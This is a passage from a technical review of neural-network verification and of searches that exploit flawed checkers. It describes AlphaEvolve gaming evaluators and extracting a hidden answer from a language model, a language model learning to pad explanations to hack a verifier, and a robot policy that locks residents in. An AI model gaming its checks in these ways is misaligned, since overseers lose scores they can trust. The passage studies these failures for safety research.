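3. Attack the finished network much more heavily, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks, and discard every planted counterexample that these attacks find.

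A verifier's own attacks are unlikely to find the remaining counterexamples. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified input. Any proof of robustness that a verifier reports for one of these instances must be wrong.

The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 instances without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every claim of robustness is false. Three verifiers reported false proofs.

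| Verifier | Affected networks | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | two with average pooling | 10 or 7 of 10, depending on settings |
| NeuralSAT | two with average pooling | 10 or 4 of 10, depending on settings |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one with tanh activations | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | two small vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

A fourth verifier, PyRAT, and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false proofs, but neither could process the transformers. No verifier produced a false proof for the other 21 networks.

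The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were both caused by a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it returned wrong bounds without warning for networks where the window moved by a different amount. Its developers have fixed the bug, but before that, an engineer comparing network designs by their certified robustness might have chosen one because of it. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

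Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one test, they narrowed the ranges that the verifiers use, which makes the proofs unsound. The first false proof appeared only after they narrowed them by 26 to 50 per cent. In another, the verifiers skipped some cases they should have checked, and false proofs appeared only when they skipped 38 to 45 per cent of new cases. They take these results as evidence that the benchmark works, but the results also suggest that a verifier with a fairly serious bug could pass.

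The planted points lie in the outer 2 per cent of the permitted range, so narrowing the range by slightly more than 2 per cent excludes them from the region that the verifier checks. Presumably these networks are so hard to verify that the faulty verifiers still couldn't complete a proof. Policy synthesis would have less of this protection, because it favours policies that are easy to verify.

### False proofs in the 2025 competition

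*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools. The competition's main track included 50 instances from SoundnessBench, all with counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT answered 42, finding counterexamples for 30 and reporting false proofs for the other 12. CORA found no counterexamples and reported 18 false proofs.

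A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers computed the scores twice because some counterexamples worked on one machine but narrowly failed on another due to rounding differences. One scoring rule required a counterexample to violate the specification when the organisers reran it, while the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

| | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
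|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT's points on SoundnessBench | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA's points on SoundnessBench | 180 | −2,700 |
| NNV's points on CIFAR-100 | 1,900 | −1,140 |
| Incorrect results in the main track, all tools | 62 | 495 |

Without the tolerance, the 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench earned points. False proofs also earned points on a set of 200 instances from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, reported 190 proofs there, and α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. The organisers rejected the same number of NNV's results when they applied the tolerance. Without it, NNV came first on this benchmark. An engineer who picked the verifier with the most proofs would have chosen NNV over α,β-CROWN, which had 100. Choosing a verifier by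 its score therefore has the same problem as choosing a policy by its score, because errors in its favour make it more likely to be chosen.

Of the 495 incorrect results, 437 came from SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and whose developer describes its claims of safety as "high-confidence but unsound". The other six tools produced the remaining 58, compared with about 6,400 accepted proofs. Besides false proofs, the total may include some counterexamples that tools reported but failed to supply in valid form. Errors can also go uncounted, because the competition accepted a proof unless some tool produced a valid counterexample.

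### Repairs and their costs

One repair is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In single precision, it places 10⁸ + 1 between 10⁸ and 10⁸ + 8. Subtracting 10⁸ gives the range from 0 to 8, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the result of ordinary rounding, 0. But the range can miss the robot's result if the verifier and the robot perform the operations in different orders. If the verifier evaluates (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1, its range contains only 1, while a robot that evaluates (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ still gets 0.

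Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that bounds on the exact result need not hold for the deployed network. Different hardware may add numbers in a different order, and with parallel processing the order can change between runs. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour correctly. A verifier would have to allow for every order the robot's hardware might use, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation.

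Allowing for rounding can also make bounds much looser. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier that accounts for single-precision rounding, and found that it certified almost nothing on four of five networks. His own method adds an allowance for the network's rounding errors to the Lipschitz check. It lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements from a more precise run of the network recovered most of them. The allowance would steer a policy search away from large internal terms, because they would lower the bound. However, the method doesn't cover activation functions that introduce rounding themselves, such as tanh. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the separate program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

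Exact arithmetic removes rounding from the verifier but takes a lot of computing time. Murray describes the exact calculation of the required Lipschitz constants as prohibitively slow for large networks. Jia and Rinard doubt that exact solvers would be fast enough for complete verification, and point out that the solvers' results would hold only if the network also ran in exact arithmetic. They also reject the faster alternative of leaving a small safety margin, such as verifying for changes of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because an attacker who controls the weights may be able to magnify rounding errors beyond any such margin.

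Quantised networks avoid the problem by restricting weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps. If both steps are 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the computed sum is wrong by less than 1/512, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer, whatever the hardware or the order of addition. However, coarse steps leave fewer policies to choose from. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

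Some verifiers produce a proof that a small, independent program can check. Suppose a collision would require two numbers x and y with x − y ≥ 1 and y − x ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 1, so no collision is possible. Finding the right inequalities to add may take a long search, but the checker only has to do the addition. A mistake in the search leads to a rejected proof instead of a false certificate.

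The checker has to derive the inequalities from the network itself. If it accepted them from a verifier that had misread a pooling layer, it could approve a valid proof about the wrong network. Verifiers also have to do extra work to record a proof for every case they consider. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing methods are tied to particular verifiers. The competition report by Kaulen and colleagues lists mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. A correct proof about real numbers still doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

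### A second verifier kept out of the search

Engineers can also run the search with one verifier and then check the final policy with another. If a bug in the first verifier caused the policy's high score, the second verifier will probably not certify the policy unless both verifiers have the same bug.

The pooling bug shows that two verifiers can share a mistake. With one choice of settings, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs on all ten affected instances. PyRAT and Marabou didn't share the bug, but on the average-pooling networks they also failed to prove robustness for any instance without a planted counterexample. An engineer would therefore have learned very little from their failure to confirm a proof. A second verifier is a useful check only if it can usually certify policies of the same kind.

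There may be no suitable second verifier to check a proof. One competition benchmark had 80 questions about the stability of a learned controller for a quadrotor drone. α,β-CROWN produced 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, but no other tool in the competition has results for the benchmark, so none checked those proofs.

The second verifier also loses its independence if engineers restart the search each time it rejects a policy. They then select for policies that pass both verifiers, including any that exploit errors in both. If the second verifier produces a counterexample, using it to find the bug is better than restarting. Engineers can do this without trusting either verifier, by running the network on the counterexample and checking the output.

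### Whether ordinary policy searches find these bugs

None of these five works reports an ordinary policy search finding a verifier bug. Jia and Rinard, Murray, and Szász and colleagues altered or built networks specifically to mislead a verifier, and Zhou and colleagues trained theirs to contain hidden errors.

The competition's closest example is a benchmark of safety certificates trained for nine control tasks. CORA got one of the 12 instances wrong, but the report doesn't specify whether the error was a false proof or an invalid counterexample. There is also no sign that anyone trained the certificates against CORA, so the result isn't evidence that a search exploited a bug.

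Ordinary networks can trigger verifier errors. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen occasional wrong answers from MIPVerify and an older verifier, Reluplex, on large benchmarks. MIPVerify had also returned invalid numbers for pruned networks. Pruning removes some of a network's weights and is a common way to make it smaller.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that searches don't find such bugs, because a policy that exploited one would have a high certified bound and look like a success unless someone checked it another way. Researchers could test whether searches find them by putting a known bug into a verifier, as Zhou and colleagues did, and running a policy search against it. They could then score the policies from each stage of the search with the correct verifier. If the search exploits the bug, the faulty scores should exceed the correct ones by a growing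 margin as the search continues.

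## Search and training runs that exploited flawed checkers

Outside control engineering, researchers working on mathematics and language models have seen ordinary searches and training runs exploit errors in the checkers that scored them. In several cases, they could also calculate the correct score and measure how far the checker's score had diverged from it.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind program that searches for mathematical objects, such as tight packings of shapes or counterexamples to conjectures. A large language model writes variants of the best programs so far, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the high scorers become the basis for further variants. These programs usually run their own searches, with a time limit of perhaps 100 seconds, so one call to the language model can produce a program that tests millions of candidates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano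 and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several.

They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One cause they name is an evaluator that checks only a finite list of points for a condition, such as positivity, that must hold everywhere.

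Suppose an evaluator tests whether a function is positive between 0 and 1 by computing it at the points 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. The function cos(2πNx) passes because it equals 1 at all these points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. If the score also rewards a low average, the search can raise the score without limit, because for any number c, the function (c + 1)cos(2πNx) − c equals 1 at every grid point and has an average of −c. The average of a truly positive function can't fall below zero.

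Doubling the number of grid points catches cos(2πNx), but cos(4πNx) still passes. Limiting how fast the function may change, as Žikelić and colleagues do for their certificates, is more reliable. If the slope is at most S, the function can fall by at most S/(2N) between a grid point and the nearest midpoint, so it is positive everywhere if it exceeds S/(2N) at every grid point. Because the slope of cos(2πNx) reaches 2πN, the function would have to exceed π at every grid point. It never exceeds 1, so it fails the check.

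### Impossible scores

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For a function f whose total size is 1, the overlap at shift t is the integral of f(x)f(x + t). The aim is to make the smallest overlap, over all shifts from 0 to 1, as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that the best achievable value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function whose integrals the evaluator got wrong, which gave it an impossibly high score.

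Georgiev and colleagues didn't rerun this problem, but they say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. This would remove the loophole, because the overlap of such a function changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the step width. Its lowest value therefore occurs at one of those multiples or at an end of the range, so checking these finitely many shifts gives the exact minimum.

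Another loophole appeared in a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with connections between some of the pairs. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs that are connected, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are connected. The problem asks for the lowest possible triangle density at each edge density. The answer is a known curve, so the problem served as a test. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each plotted on a chart by its two densities. The evaluator joined neighbouring points on the chart with straight lines and rewarded a small area under those lines.

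However, the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. A graph with an edge density of 1/2 can have a triangle density of 0, and one with an edge density of 2/3 can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. Midway between them, at 7/12, the straight line gives 0.111, but the lowest possible value is 0.119. The search placed its points where the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, so the area came out smaller than the true minimum. Every graph it supplied was genuine, but the evaluator's straight lines underestimated the minimum triangle density between them.

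The repair again used a limit on the rate of change. The true curve never falls and has a slope of at most 3. From each point, the new evaluator therefore draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and counts the area under all of these lines. In the example, the value at 7/12 becomes 0.222. This upper limit is valid but loose, and the search can lower it only by finding more graphs. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

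Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error in the graph problem because the score was better than a proven optimum. A policy search usually has no known optimum that would reveal such an error.

A third loophole was in a checker that included a language model. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden function. The programs could pay for values of the function, or for answers from a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. The search began to favour programs whose questions made the model reveal the function, for instance in a reply that began by discussing whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the replies to "yes" and "no". This stopped the leak, but many of the replies were wrong, especially for complicated functions.

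### Fast checks during the search, careful checks at the end

Georgiev and colleagues took precautions for other problems. In one, where the evaluator had to locate the last point at which a function changes sign, they compared a fast evaluator using floating-point arithmetic, which they call leaky, with a slower one using exact fractions. In another, about cylinders that all touch one another, the search could have exploited numerical errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100.

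The most careful check was for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. Standard geometry software accumulated hard-to-control errors over thousands of intersections. Georgiev and colleagues instead represented the object as a cloud of points, moved it in very small steps, and verified which points stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best object at 1.84 and prove that it is at least 1.81. The best earlier candidate has an estimated volume of 1.77, so the new object appears to be larger even at its proven minimum.

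An engineer can treat policies in the same way, using a fast approximate verifier during the search and a sound one on the final policy. The sound verifier prevents a false certificate, but the search may still have wasted days improving a policy that only appeared safe under the approximate check.

### Training a language model against seven flawed verifiers

AlphaEvolve's loopholes were accidents, so they don't show which kinds of error do the most damage. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this by corrupting a verifier in seven known ways and training a language model against each version. They also computed the correct reward for every answer, but didn't use it in training.

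The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, an ordered list of rules that allows or blocks a software agent's actions. A gate receives ten features of a request, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. These have only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision. Suppose a gate blocks any request that sends confidential data to an outside domain. If it blocks a request under this rule, the confidentiality flag and the domain form a minimal sufficient reason. With those two features fixed, the gate blocks the request whatever the other eight are, and neither feature is enough alone.

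The exact reward combines two measures of the features an explanation cites. Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall R is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. The reward is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision. If the eight included those three, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the reward is 0.55.

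Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited the verifiers. They wrote test explanations with known faults for 60 requests and measured each verifier's "selection error", which is how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. They also measured whether each verifier's scores were too high on average ("optimistic") or too low ("pessimistic").

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. At each step, the model wrote several explanations of the same decision, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. Before training, the true reward on gates not used in training was 0.731. The table shows the true reward after training, with two figures where there were two runs.

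| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | ignores the cited features | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | no penalty for surplus features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | measures recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | misreads 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
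| Noise, 30% | misreads 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | confuses similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated gate | lacks one rule | 0.042 (for the most important rule) | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | a language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training gates.)

### Four outcomes

Exact reward raised the true reward to a mean of 0.871. The flawed verifiers led to four different outcomes.

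The sufficiency verifier led to padding. It checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and adding irrelevant features can't make them insufficient. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. At the end of the first run, the verifier's score on the unfamiliar gates was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier had a similar effect, with a final score of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

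The outcome-only verifier gave the model almost nothing to learn from. It checks only whether an explanation states the right decision, which the model could already do. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the explanations of each decision got the same score, so none was above average and the step gave no signal. The final true reward of 0.714 is within measurement error of the starting value.

Random misreadings weakened the signal. An error rate of 5 per cent did little harm, but a rate of 15 per cent affects about 80 per cent of explanations, because each explanation has ten chances for an error. At 15 and 30 per cent, the final true rewards were about as low as with the sufficiency verifier. The noisy verifiers' own training scores ended between 0.35 and 0.52, which would have clearly warned a developer of trouble, whereas the sufficiency verifier's scores were nearly perfect.

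The coarse categories, the outdated gate and the language-model judge did little or no harm. A gate without its most important rule gets 10 per cent of all decisions wrong, but it seldom changes which of two explanations scores higher. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, because the judge scored the model's first explanations at 0.884 on average, when the true average was 0.731. The audit had correctly suggested that the model would not.

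### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their results:

damage ≈ β · s · u

The formula estimates damage as β × s × u, where damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps that gave any signal. β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the estimated damage is 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. The formula was fitted to 13 runs that had already finished, so its close fit to those runs isn't a test of it.

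A replication used different software, two base models and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten of its new runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. The model padded its explanations in all ten. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, by a factor of 3.2, compared with 2.3 in the original runs. The uncertainty interval for the new factor runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the new runs support the direction of the effect but provide little support for its size.

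The amount of damage didn't replicate. The sufficiency verifier had lowered true reward by 0.218 in the original runs, but lowered it by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including the number of trainable weights, numerical precision and longer training, and none accounted for the difference. One model's true reward barely fell when it started at 0.672, but fell by 0.087 when more preparatory training had raised its starting point to 0.764. A more capable model may be better at finding the loophole, though this is a single comparison.

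The experiment also exposed a weakness in the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on real access policies from public software. The model that had learned to pad its explanations cited nearly every feature, yet it got the highest average reward, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact reward. The reward formula penalises padding too lightly on these policies, and because of this gap in the specification, even a flawless calculation of the reward ranks the wrong model first.

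### Picking the best of 2,048 programs

A search can exploit a flawed checker without any training. Best-of-N selection, for example, generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used this method to compare a sound checker with a learned one.

The task is to find a hidden program made of four operations, each chosen from six, such as "add 1", "double" and "square". A candidate's true reward is the share of eight test inputs on which it gives the right output. The sound checker runs the candidate on these inputs and counts the correct outputs. The learned checker predicts the reward without running the candidate. It uses a formula, fitted to 1,000 random programs with known rewards, based on the candidate's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations occurs.

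With a single candidate (N = 1), the average reward over 60 tasks was 0.079 whichever checker was used. The average reward of the sound checker's picks rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. The average for the learned checker's picks peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, even though their predicted rewards kept rising. The learned checker's picks earned 64% of the reward of the sound checker's picks at N = 16, 40% at 128, 31% at 512 and 13% at 2,048.

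The fall requires errors concentrated among the highest scores, which agrees with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result about the tails of the difference between measure and goal. Ordinary noise would not explain it. Reddy and Karmakar prove that if scores and true rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected true reward of the highest-scoring candidate is ρ times its expected score, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Adding candidates then always helps, though more slowly than with a sound checker.

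The decline also depends on the task. In a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, the learned checker's picks stopped improving but didn't get worse. At N = 4,096, a simple learned checker's picks still achieved only 32% of what the sound checker's picks achieved.

Reddy and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of computer code. A model instructed to mislead the judge failed to raise the scores. But choosing the highest-scoring answers from honest attempts produced gaps of about 0.53 between the judge's score and the results of running the code, so selection can exploit a judge's weaknesses even when no answer was written to do so.

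One remedy is to run the programs that the learned checker rates highest in each round, add the results to the checker's data and refit it. Labels collected this way were about ten times as useful as the same number of labels on random programs. Training a language model against a fixed learned checker cut the true reward by 90 per cent. Continually refitting the checker on real results for 10 per cent of cases kept the true reward about six times as high as with the fixed checker. This resembles refitting a robot's model after each new policy, except that running a bad program is harmless.

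### Pessimistic on average

Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to make a verifier pessimistic if they can't make it accurate. In their audit, "pessimistic" describes an average over test cases. A certified lower bound seems to follow their advice already, and in a stricter sense, because a sound bound doesn't overstate safety in any case.

Suppose a verifier scores 1,000 policies. For 999 of them, the model safety probability lies between 0.88 and 0.92 and the verifier reports exactly 0.10 less. The remaining policy has a safety probability of 0.60, but a bug gives it a score of 0.90. On average, the verifier's scores are 0.0996 too low. If the 999 probabilities all differ, the verifier ranks 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrongly, a selection error of 0.2 per cent. By both measures it looks better than any of the flawed verifiers in the experiment. A search for the highest score will still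 choose the policy that fails 40 per cent of the time. An audit of 60 random policies would miss that policy 94 per cent of the time.

The language-model judge had a milder form of this problem. Its scores were 0.067 too low on average over the test explanations in the audit, but about 0.15 too high for the explanations that the model itself wrote at the start of training. Whether a verifier is optimistic on average therefore depends on which cases are included, and a search changes which cases matter.

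The verifier's average optimism can't be the cause of the padding either. Training compares each score with the average for the same decision, so subtracting 0.5 from every score of the sufficiency verifier would make it pessimistic on average without changing training, and the model would pad its explanations just as much. Reddy and Karmakar use the same fact in one of their proofs, where the best-of-N pick stays the same under any change that keeps the scores in order. Optimism predicted damage in these experiments probably because the optimistic verifiers all rewarded something the model could easily do more of.

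Subtracting a large enough constant from the sufficiency score would make it a sound lower bound on the true reward, but the model would still learn to pad, and the bound, though true, would be useless. Soundness would only prevent the score from exceeding the true reward, as it does when the score is 0.940 and the true reward is 0.667.

The finding that pessimistic verifiers only weaken the signal may not apply to safety bounds, because most of the clear damage from those verifiers came from random noise. The looseness of interval arithmetic is systematic, so a search can adapt to it, as the image classifiers did.

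Engineers could measure this by applying the audit of Arunkumar and colleagues to pairs of policies and counting how often the less safe policy has the higher certified bound. The system would need to be small enough to compute p_M accurately, such as the heated room of Jagtap and colleagues. Policies A and B from the first section would count as one such error. The pairs should include policies from late in a search as well as random ones.

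## Guaranteed Safe AI: the proposal to certify advanced systems

Some researchers want to certify AI systems far more capable than the robots and classifiers discussed in earlier sections. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of such systems should have to support quantitative safety claims, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They think testing alone can't provide this support. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

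### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The safety specification assigns every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier computes or estimates this number, usually as a range. A system counts as guaranteed safe if the range lies within permitted limits, for instance entirely above 0.999.

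Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: logical formulas in which neural networks recognise human concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
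| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests that also examine the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. A level 8 verifier runs a test that covers a known share of all possible situations in a limited time, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

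On these scales, Wicker and colleagues' point-mass robot would have roughly a level 1 world model (a trained network), a level 3 specification (hand-written, for one limited property) and a level 9 verifier. A high verifier level doesn't compensate for a low level elsewhere.

### Where policy search comes in

The framework doesn't restrict how developers produce the AI system, so they may optimise it against the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues even call it crucial to use formal methods while designing AI components, including during training. The programs that learn a policy and its certificate together already do this.

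"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" explicitly warns that, because of Goodhart's law, the specification may need to be highly accurate for a system with strong optimisation or planning abilities. Such a system could also exploit errors in the world model and the verifier.

They also suggest reducing the pressure to optimise by giving the specification's score a maximum, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and gain nothing from further optimisation. Developers could go further and stop the search at the first policy whose score is within the permitted limits.

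Stopping early helps only if good policies are more common than faulty ones that pass verification. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 meets the requirement and passes, while one in a million passes only because of a verifier bug. A search that tries random candidates and stops at the first pass returns a faulty policy about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the bug produces top scores, a search for the highest score among ten million candidates would almost certainly return a faulty policy. But if the requirement is so hard that only one candidate in ten million meets it, faulty policies that pass outnumber good ones by ten to one, and the search that stops early also returns a faulty policy 91 per cent of the time.

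### Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

One candidate for the verifier checks each action at run time, before the system takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of theories about the world. Each theory has a prior and a posterior probability, and predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Because nobody knows which theory is true, the method uses the highest harm probability predicted by any theory that is still plausible given the data.

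To decide what is plausible, rank the theories by posterior probability and choose a small number α. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting bound is never below the true harm probability, for any action at any time. It has three conditions:

- The theories form a list, which may be infinite.
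- The true theory is on the list, with a prior probability above zero.
- α is less than δ times that prior probability.

The observations may depend on one another and on the agent's earlier actions. The proof uses the same inequality as the supermartingale certificates. If P is the posterior probability of the true theory, then 1/P never rises on average as data arrive. The chance that 1/P ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it never grows that much, P stays above α and the true theory stays among the plausible ones.

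A simpler rule is enough if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories describe the same distribution. This rule selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. The bound is valid once there are enough data for the true theory to have the highest posterior, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data that takes.

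### Three theories about a floor

Suppose a robot could drive quickly past a table on a floor that may be dry, dusty or polished. The three theories, one for each floor condition, start with equal priors of 1/3, and the recordings so far have produced the posteriors below. Action A is the fast drive. Action B is the same drive with a badly balanced load, which adds risk on dry and dusty floors.

| Floor | Posterior | Harm probability, A | Harm probability, B |
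|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dusty | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Polished | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Action A has a harm probability of 0.042, averaged over the theories. If the engineers use this average and allow up to 0.15, they will permit the action, although it causes harm 60 per cent of the time on a polished floor.

For the cautious bound with δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033, so we use α = 0.03. The dry and dusty floors qualify as plausible. The polished floor also qualifies, because its posterior of 0.05 is above 0.03 × 1. The bound is therefore 0.60, and the robot is not allowed to drive past quickly. If further recordings reduce the posterior of the polished floor to 0.02, that theory no longer qualifies and the bound for A falls to 0.02.

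An engineer could also exclude the polished floor immediately by setting α to 0.1. But this requires δ to be above 0.3, so the guarantee would hold with less than 70 per cent confidence.

### An agent that searches for permitted actions

The cautious bound covers all actions at once, just as PAC-Bayes bounds cover all distributions over policies, so an agent can't make it false by searching through the actions. With probability up to δ, however, the true theory drops off the list of plausible ones. The agent may then find many actions that only the missing theory would have ruled out.

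The simpler rule is much easier to exploit before its guarantee takes effect. For action A, the products of posterior and harm are 0.007, 0.005 and 0.030. The polished floor has the largest product, so the bound is 0.60 and the rule rejects A. For action B, the products are 0.070, 0.025 and 0.030. The dry floor has the largest, so the bound is 0.10 and the rule permits B, even though B is at least as dangerous as A on every floor. An agent looking for ways to get its fast drive past this check could find that unbalancing the load works. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its guarantee holds only once the true theory has the highest posterior. If the floor is polished, that hasn't happened yet.

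Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game with ten slot-machine arms. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. With 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the cautious bound rejected almost every action. Higher values of α allowed more reward but also more explosions.

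When α was large, the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability far more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, it was usually too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues tested the bound with an agent that chose actions at random. An agent seeking high rewards would choose dangerous actions more often, so the bound would be too low more often.

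Real applications would make both problems harder. If the true theory has a prior of one in a billion, 99 per cent confidence requires α to be below 10⁻¹¹, and any theory with a posterior above that can block an action. Bengio and colleagues call this overcaution an open problem. A neural network would also have to estimate the posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator. Judging by the learned checkers in the previous section, this is a serious concern.

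### A robot that locks the doors

Even an exact bound covers only the harm that the specification describes. Suppose a robot carries medicine round a care home, and the specification requires a probability of at least 0.999 that it completes each day without a collision. Each time it meets somebody in a corridor, it has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting them. One policy drives carefully and meets eight people a day, so its safety probability is 0.9999⁸ = 0.9992. Another policy locks the bedroom doors before setting off and meets only one person a day, so its safety probability is 0.9999.

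Both policies meet the specification, which doesn't mention doors. A search for the highest probability picks the one that locks residents in, because keeping people out of the corridor lowers the only risk the specification covers. A search that stops at the first policy above 0.999 might return the careful one. If the managers raise the requirement to 0.9995 as a precaution, only the policy that locks the doors passes.

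Dalrymple and colleagues discuss one answer, which is to make the specification deliberately strict, for example by requiring that the robot have no incentive to influence the world around it. This could rule out locked doors even if nobody had thought of them, but it might also stop the robot from opening a door to deliver medicine.

Another answer is a general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues outline one as a starting point, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative would have led to a better one. If being free to leave the room is worth 0.8, which is also the default, and being locked in is worth 0.3, then locking the door causes harm because leaving it unlocked would have led to the better outcome. People still have to choose these values and include the doors in the model, and they could forget the doors again.

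Developers could also learn the specification from human judgements, but most kinds of data fit several specifications equally well, however much of it they collect. A more promising idea is to have AI systems propose specifications and look for cases where two of them conflict. If one rule forbids only collisions and another also forbids confinement, they would conflict over the locked doors, and a person who saw that case could easily settle it.

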